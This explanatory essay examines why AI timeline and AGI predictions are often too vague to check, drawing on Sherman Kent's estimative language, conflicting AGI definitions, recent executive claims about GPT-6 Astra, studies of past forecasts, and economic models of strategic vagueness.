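# Strategic vagueness in AI timeline predictions and ways to make forecasters commit

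## What makes a prediction about AI timelines checkable?

An AI timeline prediction is a statement about when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has several competing definitions but roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Company executives, researchers and professional forecasters make these predictions in interviews, essays, surveys and betting markets. Investors, officials and students choosing a career act on them.

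Many predictions about AI timelines are too vague for anyone to ever tell whether they came true. Forecasters may be vague for innocent reasons, most obviously because they don't know the answer. They may also have something to gain, since vagueness protects them from the embarrassment of being proven wrong. Vagueness is strategic when a forecaster chooses it because it benefits them. Strategic and innocent vagueness look much alike from the outside, so accusing a forecaster of being strategically vague requires evidence of a motive.

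A checkable prediction includes an event, a deadline, a probability, and a judge, meaning a person or published source that will determine whether the event happened.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Suppose someone puts a 70% chance on AI "transforming medicine" by the end of 2030 and appoints the editors of a medical journal to decide. The editors can't judge the prediction because it doesn't define what would count as a transformation. Some doctors would say software that wrote up their notes was enough, while others would require a cure for cancer. Plainer verbs cause the same problem. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example of whether the robotaxi firm Waymo will "expand" to London. That could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, which would happen months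 apart.

"I am 90% sure that a novel written by AI will win the Booker Prize" has a clear event and an obvious judge, the prize committee. But it has no deadline, so although it can come true, no number of years without an AI winner can show that it was false.

A prediction with a date but no probability can't be checked if it says only that something "might" happen. Someone who says "A novel written by AI might win the Booker Prize by 2035" can claim to have foreseen it if one wins, and can point out that they only said "might" if none does.

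A checkable prediction also needs a judge agreed on in advance, which people forget. Suppose someone forecasts a 90% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will do a junior accountant's job as well as a person does. When the date comes, the company selling the software might say that it does and the accountants that it doesn't, with no agreement on whom to believe. A similar problem arose when Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet in 2016 on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product, for under $100, by the end of 2021. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that when 2021 ended, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", as "selling" or even as a restaurant, and the bet needed an arbiter.

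Forecasters can quickly test whether a question is checkable by asking if a clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer, a test they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, include an AI question that does poorly on this test: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even a clairvoyant couldn't give a definite answer, because nobody has said how to tell one AI goal from another.

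Even when a prediction has all four parts, one result does not necessarily prove the forecaster wrong, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a well-judged 70% from a badly judged 60% takes outcomes across many questions. Those outcomes can be counted only if each question gets a definite yes or no, which the four parts supply.

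### Uncertain is not the same as vague

An arrival distribution gives the probability that an event will have happened by each of a series of dates. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 80% by the end of 2060. This forecaster is very unsure, since the dates span 32 years and the remaining 20% covers "after 2060, or never". But the probabilities are exact, so with an agreed definition of AGI and someone to apply it, the first can be checked against the outcome at the end of 2028.

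The median is the date by which the event is 50% likely, here the end of 2035. The mode is the single most likely date, which the three points narrow down but don't determine. The seven years from 2029 to 2035 share 40 percentage points, or nearly 6 a year, while the next 25 years share 30, or little more than 1 a year. The mode could therefore easily be 2031. The same forecaster could truthfully say "2031 is the most likely year" and "there's a 50% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2035". If the probability peaked in 2031 at 7%, the chance of AGI by the end of that year would be only about 30%, so a headline saying the forecaster "expects AGI in 2031" would be badly misleading. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail on the late side, since AGI could arrive decades after its most likely date but only a few years before it.

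Real forecasts of when AI will arrive have a long tail of late dates. On Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the combined forecast of 1,499 people at one point gave a 25% chance of arrival before late 2026, 50% before April 2030 and 75% before April 2038, with a 1.7% chance of arrival after 2199.

Someone who says "AGI could come soon" may have far less doubt than the forecaster with the 32-year spread, or far more. Readers can't tell which, because "soon" gives no date and "could" gives little indication of probability. Tetlock (2016), in *How Much Better Can We Get*, lists the range of odds that goes with common phrases: 2% to 56% for "it could happen", 9% to 64% for "it might happen", and 22% to 89% for "it's a real possibility". Someone who thinks AGI almost impossible this decade and someone who thinks it more likely than not could both agree that "AGI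 could come soon".

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

The best-known example of this problem is a paper that the CIA's Office of National Estimates issued in March 1951 on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. The paper said an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped write it, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) answering that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

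Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Each gave a different answer, ranging from about 20% to 80%. This worried him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the Board had agreed on the wording without agreeing on how likely an invasion was, and might have been making the same mistake for months. No invasion came in 1951. In hindsight, an estimate of 20% looks good and one of 80% looks poor, but the published wording could mean either.

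With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent set out to tie words to numbers. They began with eleven phrases and tried to attach odds to each, then gave up on it as a finer scale than their evidence could support. The second attempt started from the numbers and had five steps:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
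| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds they could not estimate. They were never to modify the word, which ruled out "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". The scale has gaps, so a judgment of 15%, which falls between the two lowest steps, has no phrase. Kent also noticed that calling an important 30% risk "improbable" makes it sound smaller than the analyst intends.

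Colleagues whom Kent nicknamed "the poets" objected that the scale gave language a bogus precision. They also argued, and he conceded with regret, that however carefully a writer chooses "probable", many readers will take away only a general feeling. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion survey, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement on other expressions. In its note to Kent's essay, the CIA says that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". Writing the number itself avoids the problem of loose reading, since a reader cannot mistake 65% for 20%, but the predicted event can still be vague.

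### Why "AGI" is a weak name for an event

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." (quoted in Hanna and Bender, *The Myth of AGI*, 2025). In a leaked agreement with Microsoft, the company instead used the test of whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses a standard psychological model of human intelligence, split into ten abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

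A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. An AI that did most paid work better than people, but relied on long written notes because it could retain nothing itself, would satisfy the charter but score at most 90% on the ten-ability test. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss that score and say such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia. Conversely, an AI with an educated person's general knowledge but no professional training could score 100% and still do worse than human surgeons, lawyers and plumbers at their own jobs. A narrow product that sold well enough could meet the profit test while failing the other two; Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the iPhone.

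People also disagree about whether existing systems count as AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and spoke of an "AGI era". The consultancy Forrester judged in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra met the definition it had published 13 months earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, dates AGI to the first large language models, years before Astra. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet to learn. A researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* did not accept that Astra was AGI, saying that no definition is stable enough to judge it by.

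People who define AGI differently may still disagree after seeing more evidence of what AI can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts published definitions into five families and tests the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Only the family based on performance on a chosen set of tasks could certify that claim. One author did all the sorting and scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the specific verdicts deserve little weight now. The paper's diagnosis that definitions can cause disagreement holds up better. "Beats an educated adult at many things" and "matches an educated adult at everything" sound alike, but AI could meet the first standard years before the second.

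Metaculus forecasts for AGI differ by about three years depending on how it is defined. In 2026 the median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one, which must meet stricter criteria, so anyone who quotes "the Metaculus date for AGI" has chosen one of these two definitions.

### Turning a remark into a question

Take the remark "human-level AI is a few years away". It has a vague event, a vague deadline, no probability and no judge. The usual remedy for the event is to find a narrow, observable thing that stands in for the broad one. Bosse and colleagues, in their instructions to an AI that drafts forecasting questions, suggest replacing "war" between China and Taiwan with more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours, because "missile" is much easier to define. For human-level AI the ten-ability score can play that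 part:

> Before January 1, 2031, will an AI system that outside testers can use reach an AGI Score of at least 95%, and at least 8 of the 10 points on every ability? Scores published by the Center for AI Safety will determine the answer. If the Center has published no score for any system of 2030 by June 30, 2031, three psychologists both sides agree on today will run the tests on the leading systems available at the deadline, and their majority verdict will be final.

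The minimum for each ability prevents a high total from hiding a zero. The Center for AI Safety is the source because Hendrycks works there. Naming a source matters more than usual with this test because its authors expect different graders to arrive at different scores. The psychologists are a backup in case the Center loses interest, since sources can become unavailable. When a human expert checked 100 of the machine-written questions in the study by Bosse and colleagues, three had no valid answer because the data were unavailable. In one of those cases, a government shutdown had stopped the data collection. On Metaculus, where people write the questions and moderators review them, about 8% of questions have historically been annulled.

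A checkable prediction also needs a probability, which only the speaker can supply. "Is a few years away" sounds nearly certain, but a speaker who has to give a number may well say 60%.

The question does not fully capture the original remark. If the speaker was thinking of jobs, it tests the wrong thing, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. A developer could also train a system on material close to the tests, and it could pass without the broad ability they are meant to measure. The cutoff date is also arbitrary. If the first system qualifies in February 2031, the prediction counts as wrong even though it was not far off. Asking for probabilities at several dates, which together describe an arrival distribution, largely solves this last problem.

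Choosing a measurable stand-in for general AI remains an unsolved problem. Metaculus has spent years on its "general AI" question, whose criteria include a two-hour conversation in which human judges try to identify the machine. Even so, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, finds the definition both too strict and too loose. It requires skill in robotics, which an AI could lack while doing office work or research well, but not the ability to carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas.

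When no single question can capture a theme, Metaculus advises writing several. For example, it breaks the decline of the United States as a world power into questions about the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's place among reserve currencies and the size of the public debt. The remark about human-level AI could likewise be split into the test-score question above, a question about how many freelance jobs an AI completes to the client's satisfaction, and another about robots. The speaker would then give a probability for each question, and the three might well resolve differently.

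## How do prominent AI predictions avoid being checked?

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman ended a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Unlike a forecast, this claim about the present needed no deadline, but nobody could check it because Brockman didn't define AGI, state a clear level of confidence or name a judge.

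### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

Brockman could have used either of two OpenAI definitions of AGI. The charter's definition is based on economically valuable work. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives the other, systems that are generally smarter than humans. This second definition is hard to use, as Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, showed when she asked in Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" The charter's definition is more promising because testers could list occupations and count those in which Astra did better than people.

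Brockman instead called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to an earlier agreement with Microsoft. He then described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". These remarks come from a report in The New Stack, which Siegler (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

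Brockman's confidence is just as hard to pin down. He told reporters "I think we're there", which sounds close to certain. He also said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model", where "might" fits almost any probability. A third version, that it's "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", is true if one sensible person could feel that way, so its truth barely depends on AI. People can later quote the first version to credit him with foresight, or the third to defend him against a charge of hype.

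Brockman left the judgment "up to the reader to decide for themselves", and readers disagreed. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 test Astra had done extremely well on, saw meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

Brockman's remark about looking back is the closest he came to a forecast, and a survey could check something like it. For example, pollsters could ask 200 AI researchers in September 2028 when AGI first existed, and count him right if more than half chose a date within six months of Astra's launch. Without such a rule, "about this time" could cover several years.

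Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast. In July he had said on another podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, an earlier model, was already near the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's Chinese account of the interview. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a person can think a term useless and still guess when others will apply it. But if AGI is as poorly defined as Altman says, it is hard to tell what threshold he meant.

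OpenAI was far more exact about Astra's test results. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. Outsiders can dispute these figures. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, gives the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and readers can ask why the two differ. Franzen also notes that Astra ran inside OpenAI's own supporting software, while rival models may have used different setups. The setup could matter a great deal, because in August Nvidia had reported 100% on the public part of ARC-AGI-3 by building a better system around a model.

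None of these scores settles whether Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a very specific part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

Brockman's vagueness may have been strategic, and OpenAI certainly benefited from it. Siegler predicted that every headline would carry the "AGI era" line, and Fried's and Franzen's both did, yet the company had made no formal claim that critics could hold it to. Brockman also had a direct invitation to commit and didn't take it.

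But benefiting from vagueness doesn't prove that it was deliberate. Brockman volunteered that AGI is fuzzy, which would be odd if he were trying to pass off a vague claim as a firm one, and researchers with no product to sell also disagree about the term. Better evidence would be a private message in which he put a number on the claim and chose to keep it out of the briefing, or a habit of being precise only when it makes the company look good. The contrast between the exact test scores and the loose AGI claim is weak evidence of such a habit, because OpenAI had no result from a generally accepted AGI test to leave out.

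### Five forecasts and their missing parts

Forecasts about the future are open to the same test, with the deadline now included. Here are five well-known ones:

| Forecaster and date | Event | Deadline | Probability | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence, undefined | "A few thousand days", perhaps longer | "Possible" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI, broadly defined | Two to three years | None | None |
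| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" | None |
| *State of AI Report*, 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None | None |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", broadly defined | Before 2028 | 65% | None |

All five lack a judge. This is the easiest part to leave out, because a forecaster can sound perfectly definite without one.

Altman's forecast is the weakest of the five. In his essay *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that it was possible we would have superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in "a few thousand days". Counting in days makes the forecast sound exact, but 2,000 days from the essay's publication is March 2030, 3,000 is December 2032 and 5,000 is June 2038. He added that it might take longer, so the forecast won't have been wrong even if superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2060.

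Altman was a little more definite about robots in the July interview, saying that they would have their "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years. That gives a deadline of about July 2029, but a "ChatGPT moment" could mean that robots impress people in videos or that millions of households buy one. The prediction would be checkable if it included a sales figure.

### Two to three years from when?

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given several ranges for AGI and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 he expected it within three to five years, and in October within two to three. Other outlets cite longer ranges from talks he gave that February, so exactly how his estimate changed is disputed.

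Converting Hassabis's ranges into calendar dates shows how far he moved. If the earlier range dates from January 2026, it ran from January 2029 to January 2031. The October range runs from late 2028 to late 2029, so the early end moved about three months earlier and the late end more than a year earlier. His worry about a long delay seems to have fallen more than his expectation of a sudden arrival has risen. Someone who heard only the change from "three to five" years to "two to three" would probably miss this.

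A relative range also becomes misleading when people repeat it. Kanchwala notes that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also gave a range of two to three years, for AI that outperforms nearly everyone at nearly everything. Amodei's range runs from January 2027 to January 2028, which ends before Hassabis's begins, and the two men were describing different things, even though they sound as if they agree.

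The biggest omission in Hassabis's forecast is a probability. "Within two to three years" could normally mean either that he gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by October 2029, or that his median falls somewhere in the range, which would leave up to a 50% chance of a later date. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, he would be badly wrong under the first reading, but the delay would be unremarkable under the second.

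Hassabis has done more than most to say what he means by AGI. He wants a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Physicists could compare the system's equations with Einstein's, so there would be little dispute about the result. However, developers would need to keep every trace of later physics out of the training text, and a system might fail because too little text survives from before 1911 to train it well. Passing also wouldn't show whether the system could do practical work, such as running a shop. Even so, a forecaster could make a checkable prediction by giving a probability that some system will pass by October 2029 and naming a group of physicists to judge the result.

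### A date is not enough

Christiano, who helped develop a way to train AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". This sets a clear deadline of November 2029 but not a clear probability, because what counts as high depends on the stakes. A 5% chance is low for rain but high for a plane crash. One listener could have thought Christiano meant 5% and another 60%, much as Kent's readers interpreted "serious possibility" differently.

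It is also unclear what counts as an AI takeover. Soldiers losing control of their weapons to an AI would be an obvious case, but if companies and ministries handed over one decision after another until nobody could take them back, people might disagree for years about whether a takeover had happened. After a complete takeover, nobody would be able to grade the forecast.

Christiano probably wasn't avoiding numbers to protect himself. In 2023 he published his probabilities for various AI disasters, including a 22% chance of an AI takeover at some point. Plain words suit a public lecture, and someone who has already published a figure has little to gain from hiding one. Readers may therefore need to interpret similar wording differently depending on what else the speaker has said.

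The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, names a year in its prediction "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so the year adds little precision. Some people who use the term think AGI arrived before 2027, and others will still deny that it has arrived when 2027 is over. The report grades its own predictions, but grading this one would require choosing a definition after it was already clear which definitions made the prediction correct.

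Including a number doesn't always make a prediction easier to check either. Three days after the Astra briefing, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reported that OpenAI executives considered themselves 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an AGI system inside the company by the end of 2026. The 80% describes progress rather than probability, and nobody can measure progress toward an undefined endpoint. The remaining 20% could take a month or ten years. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Brockman's "I think we're there". The end of 2026 is a proper deadline, but only OpenAI's staff could inspect an internal system, so OpenAI would be judging its own prediction.

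### What would settle Shane Legg's 65%?

In November 2026, Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. This is the best of the five forecasts because it has a fixed date and a probability, so people can see how surprised he should be by either outcome.

Legg defines Minimal AGI as roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. This is a lower bar than Hassabis's, since most people could not have derived general relativity. The two founders may therefore agree more than their dates suggest, with Minimal AGI arriving first and the AI Hassabis describes a year or two later.

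To settle the forecast, people would need a list of tasks or a way to find them. Legg suggested a method in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. An AI would first have to match people on a broad set of tests. People would then look for mental tasks that humans can do and the AI can't. If they could no longer find any, the AI would be AGI for practical purposes.

Whether a system counts as Minimal AGI can depend on how hard testers look for failures. Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra fails at. He may well be right, and a determined search might keep finding such failures for many years, even in systems that do most office work better than people. Legg's 65% estimate looks much too high if one silly mistake is enough to rule out Minimal AGI, but it may be too low if a few hundred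 are allowed.

A workable rule would have to set a limit. For example, ten testers who don't work for an AI company could have one month with the best system available on December 31, 2027, to look for everyday mental tasks that at least nine in ten adults can do but the system fails. Minimal AGI would count as having arrived if they found fewer than 20. Legg might object to the 20 or the month, but that argument would be far more useful in 2026 than in 2028, when each side will know which answer suits it.

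### Is AI always twenty years away?

Complaints about evasive AI forecasts are much older than the current boom. One is that experts always predict human-level AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this idea on a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled. Only 95 of the predictions gave a timeline.

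To compare the 95 predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and the median expert's date if the prediction came from a group. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI slightly below or far above human level. He had to make judgment calls on phrases such as "within thirty years", which could describe a range or an end date.

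The results partly supported the complaint. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 (39%) by non-experts such as journalists and writers. The overall spread of predictions looked almost identical in the two groups, and much the same among the 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of predicting this better than non-experts.

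They also tested a rival theory, that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory fit the data poorly. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala called the expert cluster weak evidence of a preference for that range, and it is weaker still as evidence of a motive. Twenty is a round number, and people who have little idea when something will happen tend to choose round numbers. The coding also creates some twenties, because it records a forecast of "ten to thirty years" as twenty. A twenty-year prediction also gives young researchers little protection, since someone who makes one at 35 will be 55 when it fails, with a decade of work left. Journalists chose the range at least as often as experts did, although they had no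 career in AI research to protect.

In a later review, *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), the research group AI Impacts says that errors in the analysis cast doubt on the similarity between expert and non-expert predictions. The group finds weak evidence that people tend to predict AI around twenty years ahead, but little sign that a bias causes this.

AI Impacts also points out that forecasters were often predicting different things, a problem that no recoding could fix. When an interviewer asked about AI "roughly as good as humans", the researcher Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, regardless of what it could do. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, took a similar question to mean a machine that could do about 80% of human jobs. Some forecasters also name the year when AI becomes more likely than not, while others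 name the year when it becomes almost certain. When all of these are recorded as single dates, some of the disagreement that Armstrong and Sotala found among experts is bound to come from differences in how they understood the question.

### Sceptics leave parts out too

Claims by people who doubt that AGI is near can be just as hard to check. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark. He did not say what would count as one, so no achievement of Astra's would oblige him to change his mind. He also said that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself. That claim is much easier to test, since one counterexample would refute it.

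Johnson rejects the label for Astra because the definitions are too unstable. If she is right about the definitions, the natural conclusion is that nobody can tell whether the label fits, so her reason counts against a confident no as much as against Brockman's yes.

Musser recalls that the field used to redefine what separates people from machines after every advance, such as programs that beat humans at chess and Go. Some of this was surely honest learning, because chess turned out to require less general intelligence than people had assumed. But sceptics who haven't written down a criterion in advance can't easily show that they were learning rather than changing the standard to avoid being proved wrong.

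A single success would disprove the claim that "AI will never do this", so anyone who makes it takes a real risk, even though it has no deadline and so can't be proved right. Saying "not any time soon" involves almost no risk of being proved wrong, and some philosophical arguments against AI involve none. John Searle's Chinese Room argument, for example, holds that a computer could handle symbols perfectly without understanding them, so even a machine that behaved exactly like a person would not refute it.

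Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for a weaker, testable claim in such arguments. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that machines could never match minds, because any formal system contains a true statement about itself that it can't prove. Armstrong and Sotala reduce this to the claim that advanced AI will have problems with self-reference that its programmers will have to deal with. Engineers can test this claim, though Lucas might not have accepted it as a substitute for his own.

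Seven of the 95 predictions in the database gave dates after 2100, three of them from experts. The forecasters will probably not live to see whether they were right. They can still make checkable commitments by giving probabilities for earlier dates. If someone who expects AGI in 2110 also gives it a 2% chance of arriving by 2030, its arrival in 2029 would count heavily against them.

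## What does an expert gain from being vague?

Since at least the early 1980s, economists have studied why experts are vague about what they know or slant it, mostly with company earnings and economic growth in mind. In some of their models the expert gains from being vague, while in others the expert would rather be exact but is vague because nobody would believe an exact claim.

### Why a listener may not believe an exact date

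Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a speaker who knows something a listener needs to know but wants the listener to believe something slightly different. Economists call this cheap talk when the speaker can send any message without penalty and the listener can't verify it. The paper shows that in equilibrium, meaning when neither side can do better by changing its behavior, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

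Suppose the head of an AI company knows exactly when AGI will arrive, while an official thinks every date from January 2027 to December 2046 is equally likely. The official wants to plan for the true date. The executive wants the official to plan for a date one year later, perhaps to put off regulation, and the official knows this. For both of them, the harm from an error grows as the square of the error, so large errors matter much more than small ones.

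If the official believed exact dates, an executive who knew that AGI would arrive in June 2030 would say June 2031. The official would expect this and subtract a year, so the executive would say June 2032, the official would subtract two years, and so on. Neither has a reason to stop adjusting, so the official learns nothing from an exact date.

Broad ranges avoid this problem, because switching to a later range would change the official's plans by several years when the executive wants to change them by only one. The most informative set of statements that the official can believe has three ranges:

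| Statement | Range | Length | Official plans for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very soon" | January 2027 to August 2029 | 2.7 years | May 2028 |
| "Not for a few years" | September 2029 to April 2036 | 6.7 years | January 2033 |
| "A long way off" | May 2036 to December 2046 | 10.7 years | September 2041 |

Each boundary falls at the arrival date where the executive doesn't care which of two statements he makes. If AGI will arrive at the start of September 2029, he wants the official to plan for September 2030. That is two years and four months from both May 2028 and January 2033, the dates the official would plan for after hearing "very soon" and "not for a few years". If AGI will arrive any earlier, he prefers to say "very soon", and if it will arrive slightly later, he prefers "not for a few years", so the official can trust both statements. For this to hold at every boundary, each range has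 to be four years longer than the previous one, which is four times the executive's bias.

Finer ranges wouldn't be credible. If four ranges had to fit into the 20 years, each four years longer than the last, the first would have to be minus one year long. Four equal ranges of five years would fit, but the executive wouldn't use them honestly. If he knew that AGI would arrive in July 2031, he would want the official to plan for July 2032, which is closer to the middle of the second range (mid-2034) than the first (mid-2029). He would therefore name the second range instead of the first, which is the correct one.

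The executive gains nothing from the vagueness itself. With three ranges, the official's typical error is 2.5 years, compared with 5.8 years if the executive said nothing. But the official's belief typically differs from the one the executive wants to create by 2.7 years, and complete honesty would reduce that gap to one year. The executive would therefore be better off if he could commit to telling the truth.

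The number of credible ranges depends on how far apart the two sides are. A bias of about five weeks would allow ten ranges, while a bias of five years or more would make everything the executive said worthless. The direction of the bias determines where the longest range falls. If the executive wanted people to believe in an earlier date, for example to raise money, the longest range would cover the nearest dates. He could be fairly exact about distant dates, but for nearer ones he could credibly say only that AGI was "within about ten years".

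The model assumes that the official knows the direction and size of the executive's bias. Real audiences often don't, and an audience that hasn't noticed the bias will believe a precise claim. The model therefore explains vagueness best when the audience suspects bias.

### Wanting to look well informed

A forecaster who doesn't want to sway anyone about AI may still say less than she knows, because she wants people to think she has good information. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes what happens when an audience judges a forecaster by comparing the evidence her forecast seems to be based on with the eventual outcome.

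Suppose the consensus is that AGI will arrive in 2040, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 2035, halfway between them. If she gives it, an audience that trusts her will infer that her evidence pointed to 2030, and will later judge her by how far 2030 was from the actual date. But she thinks 2035 is the most likely date, so she would look better informed if the audience believed her evidence had pointed to 2035. She therefore says mid-2037, halfway between 2035 and 2040, which is what an honest forecaster with that evidence would say.

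A wary audience will correct for her shading toward the consensus, which leads her to shade more, and as with the executive, there is no stopping point. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium reveals everything she knows. In one equilibrium that does exist, she says only whether her evidence points earlier or later than the consensus. If the consensus and her evidence each have a standard deviation of ten years, the audience will take "earlier than most people think" to mean about 2034, whether her evidence pointed to 2039 or to 2029.

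Ottaviani and Sørensen call it a paradox that wanting to be seen as a good forecaster makes someone forecast poorly. They mention a 1995 report in *The Economist* that a group of London garbage collectors, who presumably had no forecasting reputation to protect, had predicted the economy surprisingly well.

The pressure to shade a forecast depends on an informative consensus. Public evidence about AGI is weak, so the pressure may be smaller for AI timelines than for economic growth. But growth figures come out within months, while it may be decades before anyone can check an AGI forecast. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, point out that if the audience never saw the outcome, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would just repeat the consensus.

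The expert again does best by being honest if the audience commits in advance to judging her only by the size of her error, which is close to the idea behind proper scoring rules. Her incentives also change if she already knows how good her information is. Well-informed people have more reason to disagree with the consensus, so disagreeing can make her look well informed.

### Competing to be the one who was right

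A prize for the best forecast pushes people away from the consensus. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model, a very large number of forecasters each name a value, and the closest share the prize. The same forecaster honestly expects 2035. Moving her entry a few months earlier hardly reduces her chance of being right, because her bell curve peaks at 2035 and is almost flat there. But it noticeably reduces the number of people she would share the prize with, because her rivals tend to cluster around 2040. In equilibrium, everyone gives their private evidence a weight of 62% rather than the honest 50%, and she enters late 2033.

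Forecasters with weaker private evidence exaggerate it proportionally more. If a forecaster's evidence had ten times the variance of the consensus, she would give it a weight of 9% in an honest forecast but 27% in the contest. This is worrying for AI timelines, where private evidence is probably much weaker than it is for next year's growth.

Even forecasters who privately agree can publish different predictions. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, models forecasters who have the same information and whose employers pay them partly for publicity. Suppose only publicity matters, and 100 forecasters agree that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in 2031 and a 2% chance of arriving in 2045. Ten will name 2031 and two will name 2045, because if fewer forecasters named a date than its probability warranted, someone could gain by switching to it. The more an employer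 cares about accuracy, the closer its forecasters stay to the average.

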